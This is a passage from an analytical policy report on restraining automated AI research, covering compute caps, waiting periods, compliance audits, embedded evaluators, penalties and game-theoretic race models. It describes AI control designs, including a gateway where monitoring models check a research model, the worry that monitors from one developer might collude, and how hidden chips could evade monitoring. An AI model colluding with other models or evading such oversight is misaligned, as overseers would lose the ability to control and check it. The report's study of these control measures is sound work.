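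Kaplan's figures also weaken the case for limiting the size of a single training run. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which puts them below the threshold in the three state laws. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever crossing it. But he calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments. That is a reason to cap the total computing power a company uses for research rather than the amount it uses for each run.

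Larsen and colleagues considered a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies train no models with a lower loss than today's for at least the next few months. They would support it but prefer other ways of slowing down. They suspect that reinforcement learning could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build better models despite the limit.

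They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods that they weren't yet allowed to use. Progress could then jump if a company broke the agreement or someone stole the methods. This stored-up progress is called an overhang. Caps and waiting periods create overhangs too, since a company can switch its chips back to research or start using models it has held back. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful on balance only if the later acceleration outweighs the time gained. Lifting the limit gradually would reduce the danger.

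### Limits that apply only after a threshold

The AI Futures Project wants to slow AI down now. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would rather prepare limits in advance and apply them only if the danger becomes clear. Under its proposal, the government would decide which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources out of that research. The company could use those resources to serve customers and develop new applications, or to research how to make models safer and society more resilient.

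This approach would direct resources much as a compute cap would, but it relies on incentives and leaves other research alone. IFP expects that AI could still advance much faster than it does today. A conditional limit does little harm if the danger never appears. It might also be easier to agree on, because someone who doubts that AI research will accelerate sharply can accept a threshold that they don't expect anyone to reach.

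IFP finds good evidence that companies are automating AI research, but only limited evidence that this has accelerated AI capabilities in general. It notes that Epoch AI's benchmark data showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. METR's assessment of Anthropic is stronger evidence of a speed-up, at least at that company, but leaves unclear how much of that speed-up was due to AI.

IFP doesn't propose specific thresholds, so its plan still depends on someone solving the measurement problem. It recommends at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would develop guidelines for managing rapid improvements in capability. It also asks how long policymakers would have to choose a response if capabilities kept growing exponentially.

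Gan's equation suggests that governments would have to act quickly. In the baseline case, a 15% cap imposed at the start of an 18-month takeoff delays the end of the takeoff by about nine months. The delay falls to about six months if the cap starts halfway through, and to less than three if it starts with three months left. A government that applied the cap only after a review as slow as METR's review of Anthropic's July models would lose part of the delay, so it would have to set the threshold well below the level of danger it wanted to avoid.

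### Whether customers or research should give way

Restraint could also mean doing more safety research without slowing AI down. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks where a company should find the computing power for this research. His hypothetical company starts by using 50% of its computing power for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk of losing control of AI from then on.

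If the company takes the computing power from customers, they get less service, but new capabilities still arrive on schedule. If it takes the computing power from capabilities research, progress slows and safety knowledge has more time to accumulate before each new capability arrives. But the company then spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models.

Customers may also lose out if the takeoff ends later. In Gan's model, capabilities research stops at the end of the takeoff, which frees half of the company's computing power. If all of it can serve customers immediately, their share jumps from 45% to 95%, so they lose a lot from a delay. It is then less harmful to take computing power from customers during the takeoff than from research. If customers can't use the freed chips, they lose much less from a delay, and research should give up some computing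 power too. The dividing line between the two cases is a customer share of 63.5% after the takeoff.

Gan cites evidence for both possibilities from Anthropic's financial filing. The company described its computing power as a single pool that it can direct to different uses, and said that demand had historically exceeded capacity. It also warned that it might be left with leased equipment poorly suited to its needs.

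Research also becomes the cheaper source if its initial share is above 64%, even if customers can use every freed chip. According to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that research should contribute in that case. However, the 73% may include safety work and other uses, so the share for capabilities research could be below 64%.

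In the main scenario, Gan allows customers to lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. Using those resources for safety research, with more of them used early on, reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule he tested that also slowed capabilities research did less than one percentage point better.

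These results suggest that a moderate amount of restraint need not delay AI's benefits much. They also raise a problem for Dean and Larsen. Their example sends most of the freed computing power to customers and raises the share for safety and other non-capabilities research only from 4% to 11%. If Gan is right about how much safety research can achieve, how the freed computing power is used may matter more than the delay. But he assumes that extra computing power reliably produces useful safety knowledge, and the starting probabilities are judgements rather than measurements. His rules also have greater drawbacks if safety research improves capabilities as a side effect, which much of it does.

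Even in the main scenario, a 51% chance of catastrophe remains. To reduce it further, a regulator would have to cut customers' services more, and each cut would hurt customers more than the last. Gan finds that once the regulator was willing to give up about a third of those services during the takeoff, slowing capabilities research would produce safety work with less sacrifice than cutting services further, whatever happened to the chips afterwards.

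## Checking compliance

A company might agree to keep its newest model out of AI research, or to limit research to 15% of its computing power, but outsiders can't watch the work these limits cover. They can see which models it sells, what it charges and what its researchers publish, but not which models its staff use, what unannounced models it has, or what a particular computing job is for.

Publicly visible evidence of compliance is weak. If new models keep arriving as fast as they did before a waiting period, the company may be cheating, or its older models may be good enough to keep research going. If prices rise, the company may have moved chips from customers to research, or demand may have grown. The evidence also comes late. Anthropic used Mythos internally for six weeks before announcing it. A 14-day wait starting on the first day of that use would have ended four weeks before the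 public knew the model existed.

Computing power is easier to observe. A UN brief on verifying frontier AI (2025) notes that inspectors can measure it and that only a few companies have much of it. But inspectors can't tell what a company's chips are being used for just from how many it has and how busy they are. A breach of a waiting period is especially hard to spot this way, because a model uses chips in much the same way whether it is answering a researcher or a customer.

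### Accounting for the chips

Lifland proposes "verified compute allocation disclosures", in which companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research, customers and other uses, and outside auditors verify the reports. The auditors have to establish that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company isn't using other chips for something else.

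Lifland argues that nearly every limit on AI research depends on accounting for a company's chips, including limits that don't mention computing power. A company could use unmonitored chips to run a forbidden model or to carry out a large training run without the required approval. It could also evade a rule that only requires safeguards, such as monitoring AI agents, by turning the safeguards off on hidden chips. If a company has to stop because it fails to meet the safeguards, someone must check that it has stopped everywhere. The main exception is an extreme measure such as switching off the chips. Lifland describes his confidence in the post's arguments as medium.

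The argument seems right, but auditors need to account for a company's chips much more completely to enforce a waiting period than to enforce a cap on research computing power, because a company can violate a waiting period with far fewer chips. Suppose a company has a million chips and auditors can account for 99% of them. The other 10,000 would add little to research under a cap, but they are enough for a team of researchers to consult a forbidden model all day.

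A LessWrong post, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, raises the related objection that totals, such as the share of computing power that goes to training, reveal little about covert work, and that inspectors need evidence about individual jobs. The post assumes the hardest case, two hostile states checking on each other, but the point also applies to a company that wants to deceive its auditor.

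To provide that evidence, the company could store a cryptographic fingerprint of every job, a short code that would change if anyone altered the job's record. The auditor later picks jobs at random, inspects their full records and perhaps reruns some of them. The company can't substitute the record of a harmless job because the fingerprint wouldn't match. If 1% of jobs are mislabelled and the auditor inspects 300, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only 0.1% are mislabelled, the chance falls to 26%, and the auditor would need to inspect about 3,000 jobs to get back to 95%. These figures assume that the auditor can recognise AI research, and the method can't detect jobs the company never recorded.

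Ginns and colleagues propose making recording automatic. In their design, a model doing AI research works in a sealed environment and can act only through a gateway, which is software that permits approved operations, logs each one and can stop any of them. A copy of the log stays outside the company. A monitoring model from the same developer as the research model checks every action. A second monitor must approve anything that isn't routine, and it reports to an external panel. It comes from a different developer because two models from one developer might share blind spots or collude. Either monitor can freeze the work, and only a person on the external panel can restart it.

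Ginns and colleagues tested the design on paper against five hypothetical incidents, and it would have stopped three before they took effect. It would give inspectors a far better record than a quarterly summary. But it covers only the models the company runs inside it, so a second copy on undeclared chips would leave no trace in the log. The design therefore also needs a full account of the company's computing power.

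### Audits, and whether AI could do them

Outside auditors compare a company's records with a written standard at set intervals. They can find that the company skipped a review or that its reported use of computing power doesn't match its job logs, but they are much less likely to find something that nobody wrote down. Auditors who come once a year also find breaches six months late on average, if the breaches are spread evenly through the year.

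More frequent audits cost more, but AI may lower the cost. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, argues that AI systems will be able to do much of the compliance work, such as running evaluations, watching for incidents and filing reports. It proposes "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. In the article's example, a law on models that could help someone engineer a pathogen would take effect only once a tool can determine whether the law covers a model, at a cost of no more than $10,000 per evaluation and with error rates of at most 1%.

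Such a tool seems well suited to sorting computing jobs, since no human team could read millions of them. But if it wrongly flagged 1% of permitted jobs, people or a better model would have to review 10,000 false alarms for every million permitted jobs.

The trigger is poorly suited to limits on AI research. The article acknowledges that a rule could start too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before AI can automate compliance. Here the two are likely to arrive close together, because a model that can reliably tell which jobs advance AI research probably understands that research well enough to do a good deal of it. Automation also can't shorten a delay that the rule itself requires. The article gives the example of a six-month period during which a company may not distribute its best models' weights, and a waiting period before a model may do research would be another.

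### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work within an AI company with access close to an employee's. They can ask questions that a fixed audit doesn't include and see things that are never reported. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues, as METR does, that testing a finished model comes too late for some of the worst risks, which arise during internal use. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testing the model alone can't reveal those procedures.

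In September 2026, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and promised that Anthropic would admit them whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have workspace in Anthropic's offices and use company equipment.

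Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI in September, but the pilot that OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower. The table compares two of the pilot's agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the two pilot agreements.

| Arrangement | Length | Access | Limits on publication |
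|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Internal tools, on company equipment | Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive information but can't veto conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems; conversations with approved employees | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information; Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
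| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected alignment tests and past transcripts | OpenAI may request redactions; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

METR is also assessing OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behaviour, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, is helping to monitor training. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees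 who aren't on the approved list.

The lack of Slack access matters a great deal for checking compliance, because researchers using a forbidden model would probably mention it in everyday messages long before it appeared in a formal document. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is also awkward, because outsiders know least about those models. Transluce could find a problem in one and be unable to tell the public.

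None of OpenAI's four assessments, as the participants describe them, sets out to check how the company divides its computing power or which models it uses to do research. They mostly examine whether models are misaligned and whether safeguards would catch it. That is reasonable, since OpenAI has no waiting period to enforce. The assessors may not manage even this narrower task. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nightingale's researchers thought OpenAI's limits on Apollo's access could prevent a definitive finding.

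Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what a check on research would need. Amodei said the evaluators' role includes verifying that the company keeps its commitments, which now include its 14-day wait. Six people with access to internal tools could plausibly check the wait by examining which accounts used a new model in its first two weeks, and for what. They would be much less able to find a group of chips that the company had hidden from them.

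### Independence

Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedding evaluators, since government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. The comparison shows that the arrangement is practical. But unlike METR's evaluators, bank supervisors work for a public authority that can order the bank to change what it is doing, and the bank can't send them away. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat no, arguing that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

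Gyges questions METR's independence partly on the basis of METR's own disclosures. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. METR's record counts against the idea that these ties have made it deferential. In its review of the February risk report, it rejected Anthropic's reasoning about automated research, and it later disputed the wording of the August report. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can criticise Anthropic only for as long as Anthropic gives it access.

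Financial dependence is a smaller problem in these arrangements than one might expect. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic's research, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

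A company keeps control over access and publication even when its evaluators refuse payment. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can request redactions from Transluce and Apollo, though Apollo's terms bar redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. The right to explain what is missing became an important protection after METR's report on Anthropic was heavily redacted. Apollo may describe how redactions affect its conclusions, and Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused.

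Transluce can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full report. Someone other than OpenAI's executives will therefore have the unredacted findings, but the committee is still part of the organisation under assessment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A law could address many of these problems by giving evaluators a right of entry, letting a regulator choose them, and requiring that the regulator receive the unredacted report.

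### Employees, and the dismissals at OpenAI

Employees often know what a computation is for, which is the hardest thing for outsiders to establish. They are also the people a company can most easily punish for talking, so the dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers matters to anyone who hopes to rely on evaluators or whistleblowers.

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating it independently. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics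 and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and added: "Talking to METR was my job." Wang wrote that OpenAI said it fired her for accessing an executive's email, but that it had given her that access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking to the press any concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them with other companies. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers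 in dispute over AI risks*).

The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. An employee can mishandle confidential information even when talking to an approved evaluator, and a company can use a confidentiality rule as a pretext. But the effect on other employees is much the same either way. If METR's official contact could lose his job over how he talked to METR, as he says OpenAI told him, a colleague with no such role has good reason to say nothing to evaluators.

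The letter also expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or reducing auditors' access. OpenAI did not end the work, and METR is one of its four assessors. The access OpenAI announced in November was narrower than Altman had promised, but no public evidence shows that the dismissals were the cause. Under Apollo's terms, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on the approved list. That may protect trade secrets, but it makes Apollo a poor place to take a confidential complaint about OpenAI.

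Whistleblower law only partly fills this gap, because the protections in California and Illinois may not cover the researcher or engineer most likely to notice a forbidden model in use. A law written for this purpose would protect any employee or contractor who reported a breach, and would name a regulator to receive the reports.

A breach is also more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If 100 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is about 63%. If only ten people know, it is less than 10%. A well-publicised dismissal can make all of them less willing to report. Automation also makes a report less likely, because fewer people witness experiments that AI agents run overnight. As AI does more of the research, whistleblowers are therefore likely to become less useful and automatic logs more important.

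### What penalty would deter

A company that cares only about money will comply if the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is greater than what it gains by cheating. Even a reliable check won't deter such a company if the fine is too small.

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $50 billion secretly breaks a waiting period for 90 days, and the lead it gains brings in extra profit equal to 5% of one quarter's revenue, or $625 million. The table shows how likely detection would have to be, under different fines, to make the breach unprofitable. These figures apply only if each law covers the breach and a court imposes the maximum fine. SB 53 would cover it only if the company had put the waiting period into its own safety framework.

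| Fine | Total for the 90 days | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Even certain detection is not enough |
| $1 million a day, as in SB 27 | $90 million | Even certain detection is not enough |
| EU AI Act, 3% of annual turnover | $1.5 billion | 42% |
| 0.1% of annual revenue a day, one way to fill the blank in SB 27 | $4.5 billion | 14% |

The $625 million value of the lead is an assumption, and probably low for a company that believes in recursive self-improvement, since a better research model helps it build the next one sooner. If the lead were worth four times as much, the European fine would not deter the company even if detection were certain, and the daily fine based on revenue would deter it only if the chance of detection were at least 56%. Fixed fines of $1 million per violation or per day are too small to deter companies of this size.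 A fine would have to grow with both the company's revenue and the length of the breach.

Fines also let the company keep what it gained. A court can order it to stop using a model, but its researchers will still know any training method the model helped them find. A delay would be a better-matched penalty. For example, a regulator could double the company's next waiting period, or keep its next model off the market for longer than the breach lasted. Kwon and Casper similarly suggest blocking product releases until a company's internal use complies with the law. Such penalties would take away the lead that was the company's reason for cheating, and the regulator wouldn't have to estimate what the lead was worth.

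## Why competition weakens restraint: models and precedents

A regulator can punish a company that secretly breaks a limit on AI research. But when developers or governments have only agreed among themselves to hold back, the main deterrent to cheating is that the others will start racing again. That may not be enough, because a cheater can gain a lot before anyone responds. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on how well these work in the long term. Game theory can at least show what an agreement to hold back needs to last.

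### When restraint sustains itself

Suppose two developers decide every quarter whether to hold back or race. Each earns R per quarter if both hold back and P if both race. If only one races, it earns T and the other earns less than P, where T > R > P. If they played for only one quarter, each would earn more by racing whatever the other did, so both would race and earn P, although both would prefer R.

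Over many quarters, cheating today can cost a developer later. Assume each holds back until it discovers that the other has raced, and from then on races permanently. A payoff next quarter counts d times as much as the same payoff now, where d is between 0 and 1, and a breach comes to light after k quarters. Holding back forever is worth R/(1 − d). A cheater earns T for k quarters and P after that, which is worth

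(T(1 − dᵏ) + P × dᵏ)/(1 − d)

Holding back is at least as good as cheating if

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The table shows how large d must be when R is 3 and P is 1. The payoffs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| Payoff from racing alone | Breach discovered after one quarter | After two quarters |
|---|---|---|
| T = 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| T = 9 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

A large research speed-up would make restraint harder by raising T, because a quarter of secret research would produce more progress. Slower discovery of cheating would add to the difficulty. An expected fine of 4 for each quarter of cheating would lower T from 9 to 5 and bring the required d back to 0.50. If the regulator catches only one in four breaches, the actual fine has to be 16 to give an expected fine of 4. If discovery takes two quarters, the expected fine has to be about 5.3 per quarter to bring the required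 d back to 0.50.

An interest rate of 10% a year would alone put d at about 0.98 per quarter, high enough to sustain restraint in every case in the table. But d also depends on how likely the contest is to still be open next quarter. A developer who sees a 30% chance each quarter that somebody wins outright has a d of about 0.68, which is too low to sustain restraint when T is 9. Believing in a fast takeoff therefore weakens restraint both by raising T and by lowering d.

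The condition also assumes that a cheater loses its advantage once the other developer responds. But a company that has secretly built a better research model keeps it after its rivals find out. If the company then earns Q per quarter instead of P, Q replaces P in the condition. If T is 9 and Q is 2, d must be at least 0.86 even if discovery takes only one quarter. If Q is 3 or more, the cheater does at least as well after discovery as it would have by holding back, so the threat of a race cannot deter it.

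False alarms can also end an agreement. If there is a 5% chance each quarter that one developer wrongly concludes the other has cheated, an agreement that both are keeping will last five years on average. The developers could agree to race only temporarily after a suspected breach, but this milder response would deter cheating less. Even when the condition holds, restraint isn't guaranteed, because both developers will race if each expects the other to.

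### More competitors, less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which each team chooses only its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The "enmity" e measures how much teams mind losing. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

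Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. If none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

Cutting precautions makes a team more likely to win, but it also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With more competitors those cases are rarer, so the team has less to lose by cutting precautions. The table applies the model's formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2. At that μ, the largest possible difference in capability matters twice as much as dropping every precaution.

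| What each team knows | Probability of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race much safer. When five teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, halving the enmity cuts the probability of disaster from 60% to 20%. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than to beat one.

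More surprisingly, knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has reason to take more risks. This seems to count against the reporting and outside evaluation that most proposals for restraint rely on. But the teams in this model choose only once, so they can't use what they learn to respond to a rival that breaks an agreement.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also concludes that more firms make a race riskier. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching human-level AI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

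They also find that when the number of companies exceeds a critical level, companies keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three work, explains that this happens because a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part. A company that dropped out would lose its chance of winning and still face the danger from its rivals. A company can therefore sincerely warn of disaster, ask for regulation that binds everyone, and still race.

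The number of firms also determines whether extra resources help. More resources per firm always bring the technology sooner, but when there are few firms they can also lower the risk, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. Restricting every firm's computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with few firms. A research compute cap is different because it leaves a firm free to use its remaining chips for safety.

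*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of competition. In its model, labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on capabilities research. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has. The takeoff period again runs from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts.

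| Situation | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs follow the common rule that is best for them jointly | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs follow a common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |

The figures for three racing labs are again assumptions from the AI Futures Project's example, and Gan set the strength of the contest to match them, so the comparisons are more informative than the figures themselves. The common rule in the fourth row is based only on the labs' own interests, yet labs would still move much more slowly under it than under competition. In this model, a racing lab accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the total danger by 33 times as much as labs acting together would require.

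The labs are less cautious for two reasons. Each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others, and each wants the prize. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If labs took full account of the danger from their own research but still competed for the prize, the probability would fall to 33%. Rules that make companies liable for the harm they cause address the first reason more than the second.

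The two models differ on what one company can achieve by slowing down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competitors should slow down too if a firm can convincingly commit to a safer pace. In Gan's model, rivals' response to a small slowdown depends on how much winning is worth. With three labs, the other two slow down only if winning is worth more than three times what each lab has whether or not it wins. If winning is worth less than that, they speed up. A company therefore cannot count on its rivals to follow its example, and whether they slow down or speed up, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

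In Gan's model, the contest would end if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also give the findings to foreign rivals, which the model doesn't cover.

### How fast rivals can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than capabilities can. Once the best model is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

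Whether the firms hold back depends on how large that risk is compared with the profit from getting ahead. Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, safety advances at half of full speed, and the risk of disaster is the same however far ahead of safety the firms are. The model then has three outcomes:

- If the risk is below 5% a year, the firms can't sustain a safe pace, and both race.
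- Between 5% and 10%, they might race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 10%, they can sustain a safe pace, and racing regardless of the rival no longer pays.

The firms in this model consider only their own profits, so they would race at a risk that society would not accept. A firm that also cared about other people's losses would hold back at a lower risk.

In the middle range, restraint also depends on how quickly a firm's hidden progress becomes public. A firm that races in secret for a year while its rival keeps to the safe pace gains a lead of six months of full-speed progress, and it keeps that lead when the rival starts racing too. If the delay is long enough, the lead is worth more to the firm than the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator.

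Knowing that a rival is close behind may tempt a firm to cut corners, but learning of a breach early lets it respond before the cheater has gained much. An agreement depends more on information about breaches than on information about who is ahead. Evaluators could report whether each company is keeping to a limit without revealing how close the companies are to each other, which largely answers the worry that information makes races worse.

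A breach must be detected early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two rival countries that have paused AI development, with the follower six months behind the leader. If the follower secretly restarts, the leader must find out and resume its own research before the follower catches up. The chance of detection needed to deter the follower is (T − R)/(T − P), the same ratio as in the repeated game. With Gan's assumed payoffs, it is only 32%. At that level, a breach would succeed about two times in three, but the expected gain still wouldn't justify risking the benefits of the agreement.

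The leader has less time to respond to cheating as the pause goes on, because both countries keep installing chips and a secret programme that starts later can catch up faster. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it waited two years. Monitoring would then have to be about twice as intensive. After 19 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would remain worthwhile for almost 32 months.

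The exact dates depend on payoffs that Gan made up and on treating even a temporary lead as valuable. In his example, the original leader would still reach the end of the takeoff first. But the general problem also applies to companies. An agreement that limits only what developers do with their chips gets harder to keep as they acquire more chips, so it needs either increasingly fast detection of violations or a limit on the chips themselves.

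### If a disaster would hit the winner too

All of this changes if racing alone is worth less than holding back together. In the repeated game, a T of 9 might be what a developer earns by racing alone if nothing goes wrong. If racing alone also has a 70% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves the developer with nothing, its expected payoff falls to 2.7, which is less than the 3 it would earn if both held back. Neither developer then gains by racing while its rival holds back.

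Economists call this an assurance game. Each side wants to do what the other does, so holding back depends on trusting the other to do the same. Suppose a developer that holds back while its rival races earns nothing. With T at 2.7 and the other payoffs as before, it should hold back only if it is at least 77% sure that its rival will too. In this game, fines matter less than evidence that the rival is really holding back.

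*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm that stops development cannot restart, and the danger comes from development, not from using what has already been built. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each can immediately see the other stop, and each knows the other is rational, neither continues past a definite point. They may both continue until disaster if news of a stop travels too slowly, or if each thinks it too likely that the other would never stop.

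In this model, faster monitoring can undo an agreement to stop at once when trust is moderate, because it can tempt each firm to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped first. A further increase in monitoring speed restores the agreement. A treaty could avoid this problem by setting a date on which everyone stops.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to governments that must choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. It finds that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in governments' own interest if uncontrolled AI would do enough harm to everyone. But governments have to agree on the size of the risk. A government that thinks the danger is small is still in the original game, where it gains by cheating, even if its rival is in an assurance game.

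Competition can make companies wait as well as rush. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that an advantage to moving first leads companies to deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a company may also delay to learn from its rivals' experiments. Such delay is more plausible for releases than for internal research, because a company can watch what happens to a rival's product but learns little from experiments the rival keeps secret.

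In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing such a game based their choices on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. This is some evidence for the assumption that restraint depends on how rivals behave. It also suggests that developers who are falling behind are the most likely to break an agreement, though volunteers in an experiment have far less at stake than an AI company.

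### The pause on recombinant DNA research

In July 1974, a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to pause some research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. They feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but the pause was "universally observed". The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975 recommended resuming the work under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those guidelines in July 1976.

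A scientist would have gained little by breaking the pause. As Yi (2025) explains in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the letter asked for a halt to only two types of experiment, adding new antibiotic resistance to bacteria and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Scientists could keep working on much else. The main reward for cheating was to publish first, which would have revealed the breach. NIH funded most of this research and could have withdrawn its support.

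Berg had stopped his own experiments earlier because he couldn't be sure that he and his staff were safe. A scientist who raced ahead might have been the first to fall ill, so researchers faced something more like an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma.

Commercial rewards soon strained the rules further. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause, and one of the inventors co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In the race that followed to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules. Yi takes such races as a sign that the rules didn't effectively control the technology. The breach came when the reward had grown, as the theory predicts, but one known breach doesn't prove Yi's claim.

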